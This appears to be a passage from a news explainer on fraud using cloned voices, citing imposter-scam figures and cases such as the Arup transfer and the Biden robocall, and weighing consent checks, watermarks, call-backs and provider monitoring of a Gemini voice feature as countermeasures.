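Cases of fraud with copied voices are well documented, but there is no reliable count of them. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in losses to imposter scams in 2024, a total that includes fake emails and callers who used their own voices. The FBI's report for 2025 counted more than 20,000 complaints that involved AI, with losses of roughly $900 million, but that covers every use of AI, including fake investment schemes. Victims also often can't tell whether a voice was synthetic. Sharon Brightwell, a Florida woman who lost $15,000 in July 2025, said the caller sounded exactly like her daughter crying, but a person imitating her daughter over a poor phone connection might also have convinced her.

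Google's consent check makes Gemini harder to use for scam calls that imitate a relative's voice, but freely available models can copy a voice without any check. A watermark doesn't help during the call. Hanging up and phoning the relative back works whichever program made the voice. A family password also works if people remember to use it when they are frightened.

**Payments at work.** In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Requiring staff to confirm large transfers through a separate, known phone number could have stopped this. Later that year, a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the company's chief executive. The executive asked the caller which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

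**Political messages.** In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. Regulators fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A watermark could have been useful here if it survived the phone line, because the same recording reached many people and journalists had time to examine it. A consent check should also have blocked the copy, unless the person making it forged the consent.

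Gemini 4 Live could make the first two kinds of fraud cheaper because, unlike a recording, it can answer questions in the copied voice. At the restaurant's rate of about 1.2 cents a minute, a five-minute call would cost six cents. Unlike the makers of free models, Google runs every call on its own servers, so it could look for a project that phones hundreds of strangers and asks each of them for money, then shut it down. Neither the consent check nor the watermark does this, and Google hasn't said how closely it monitors Live sessions in replicated voices.
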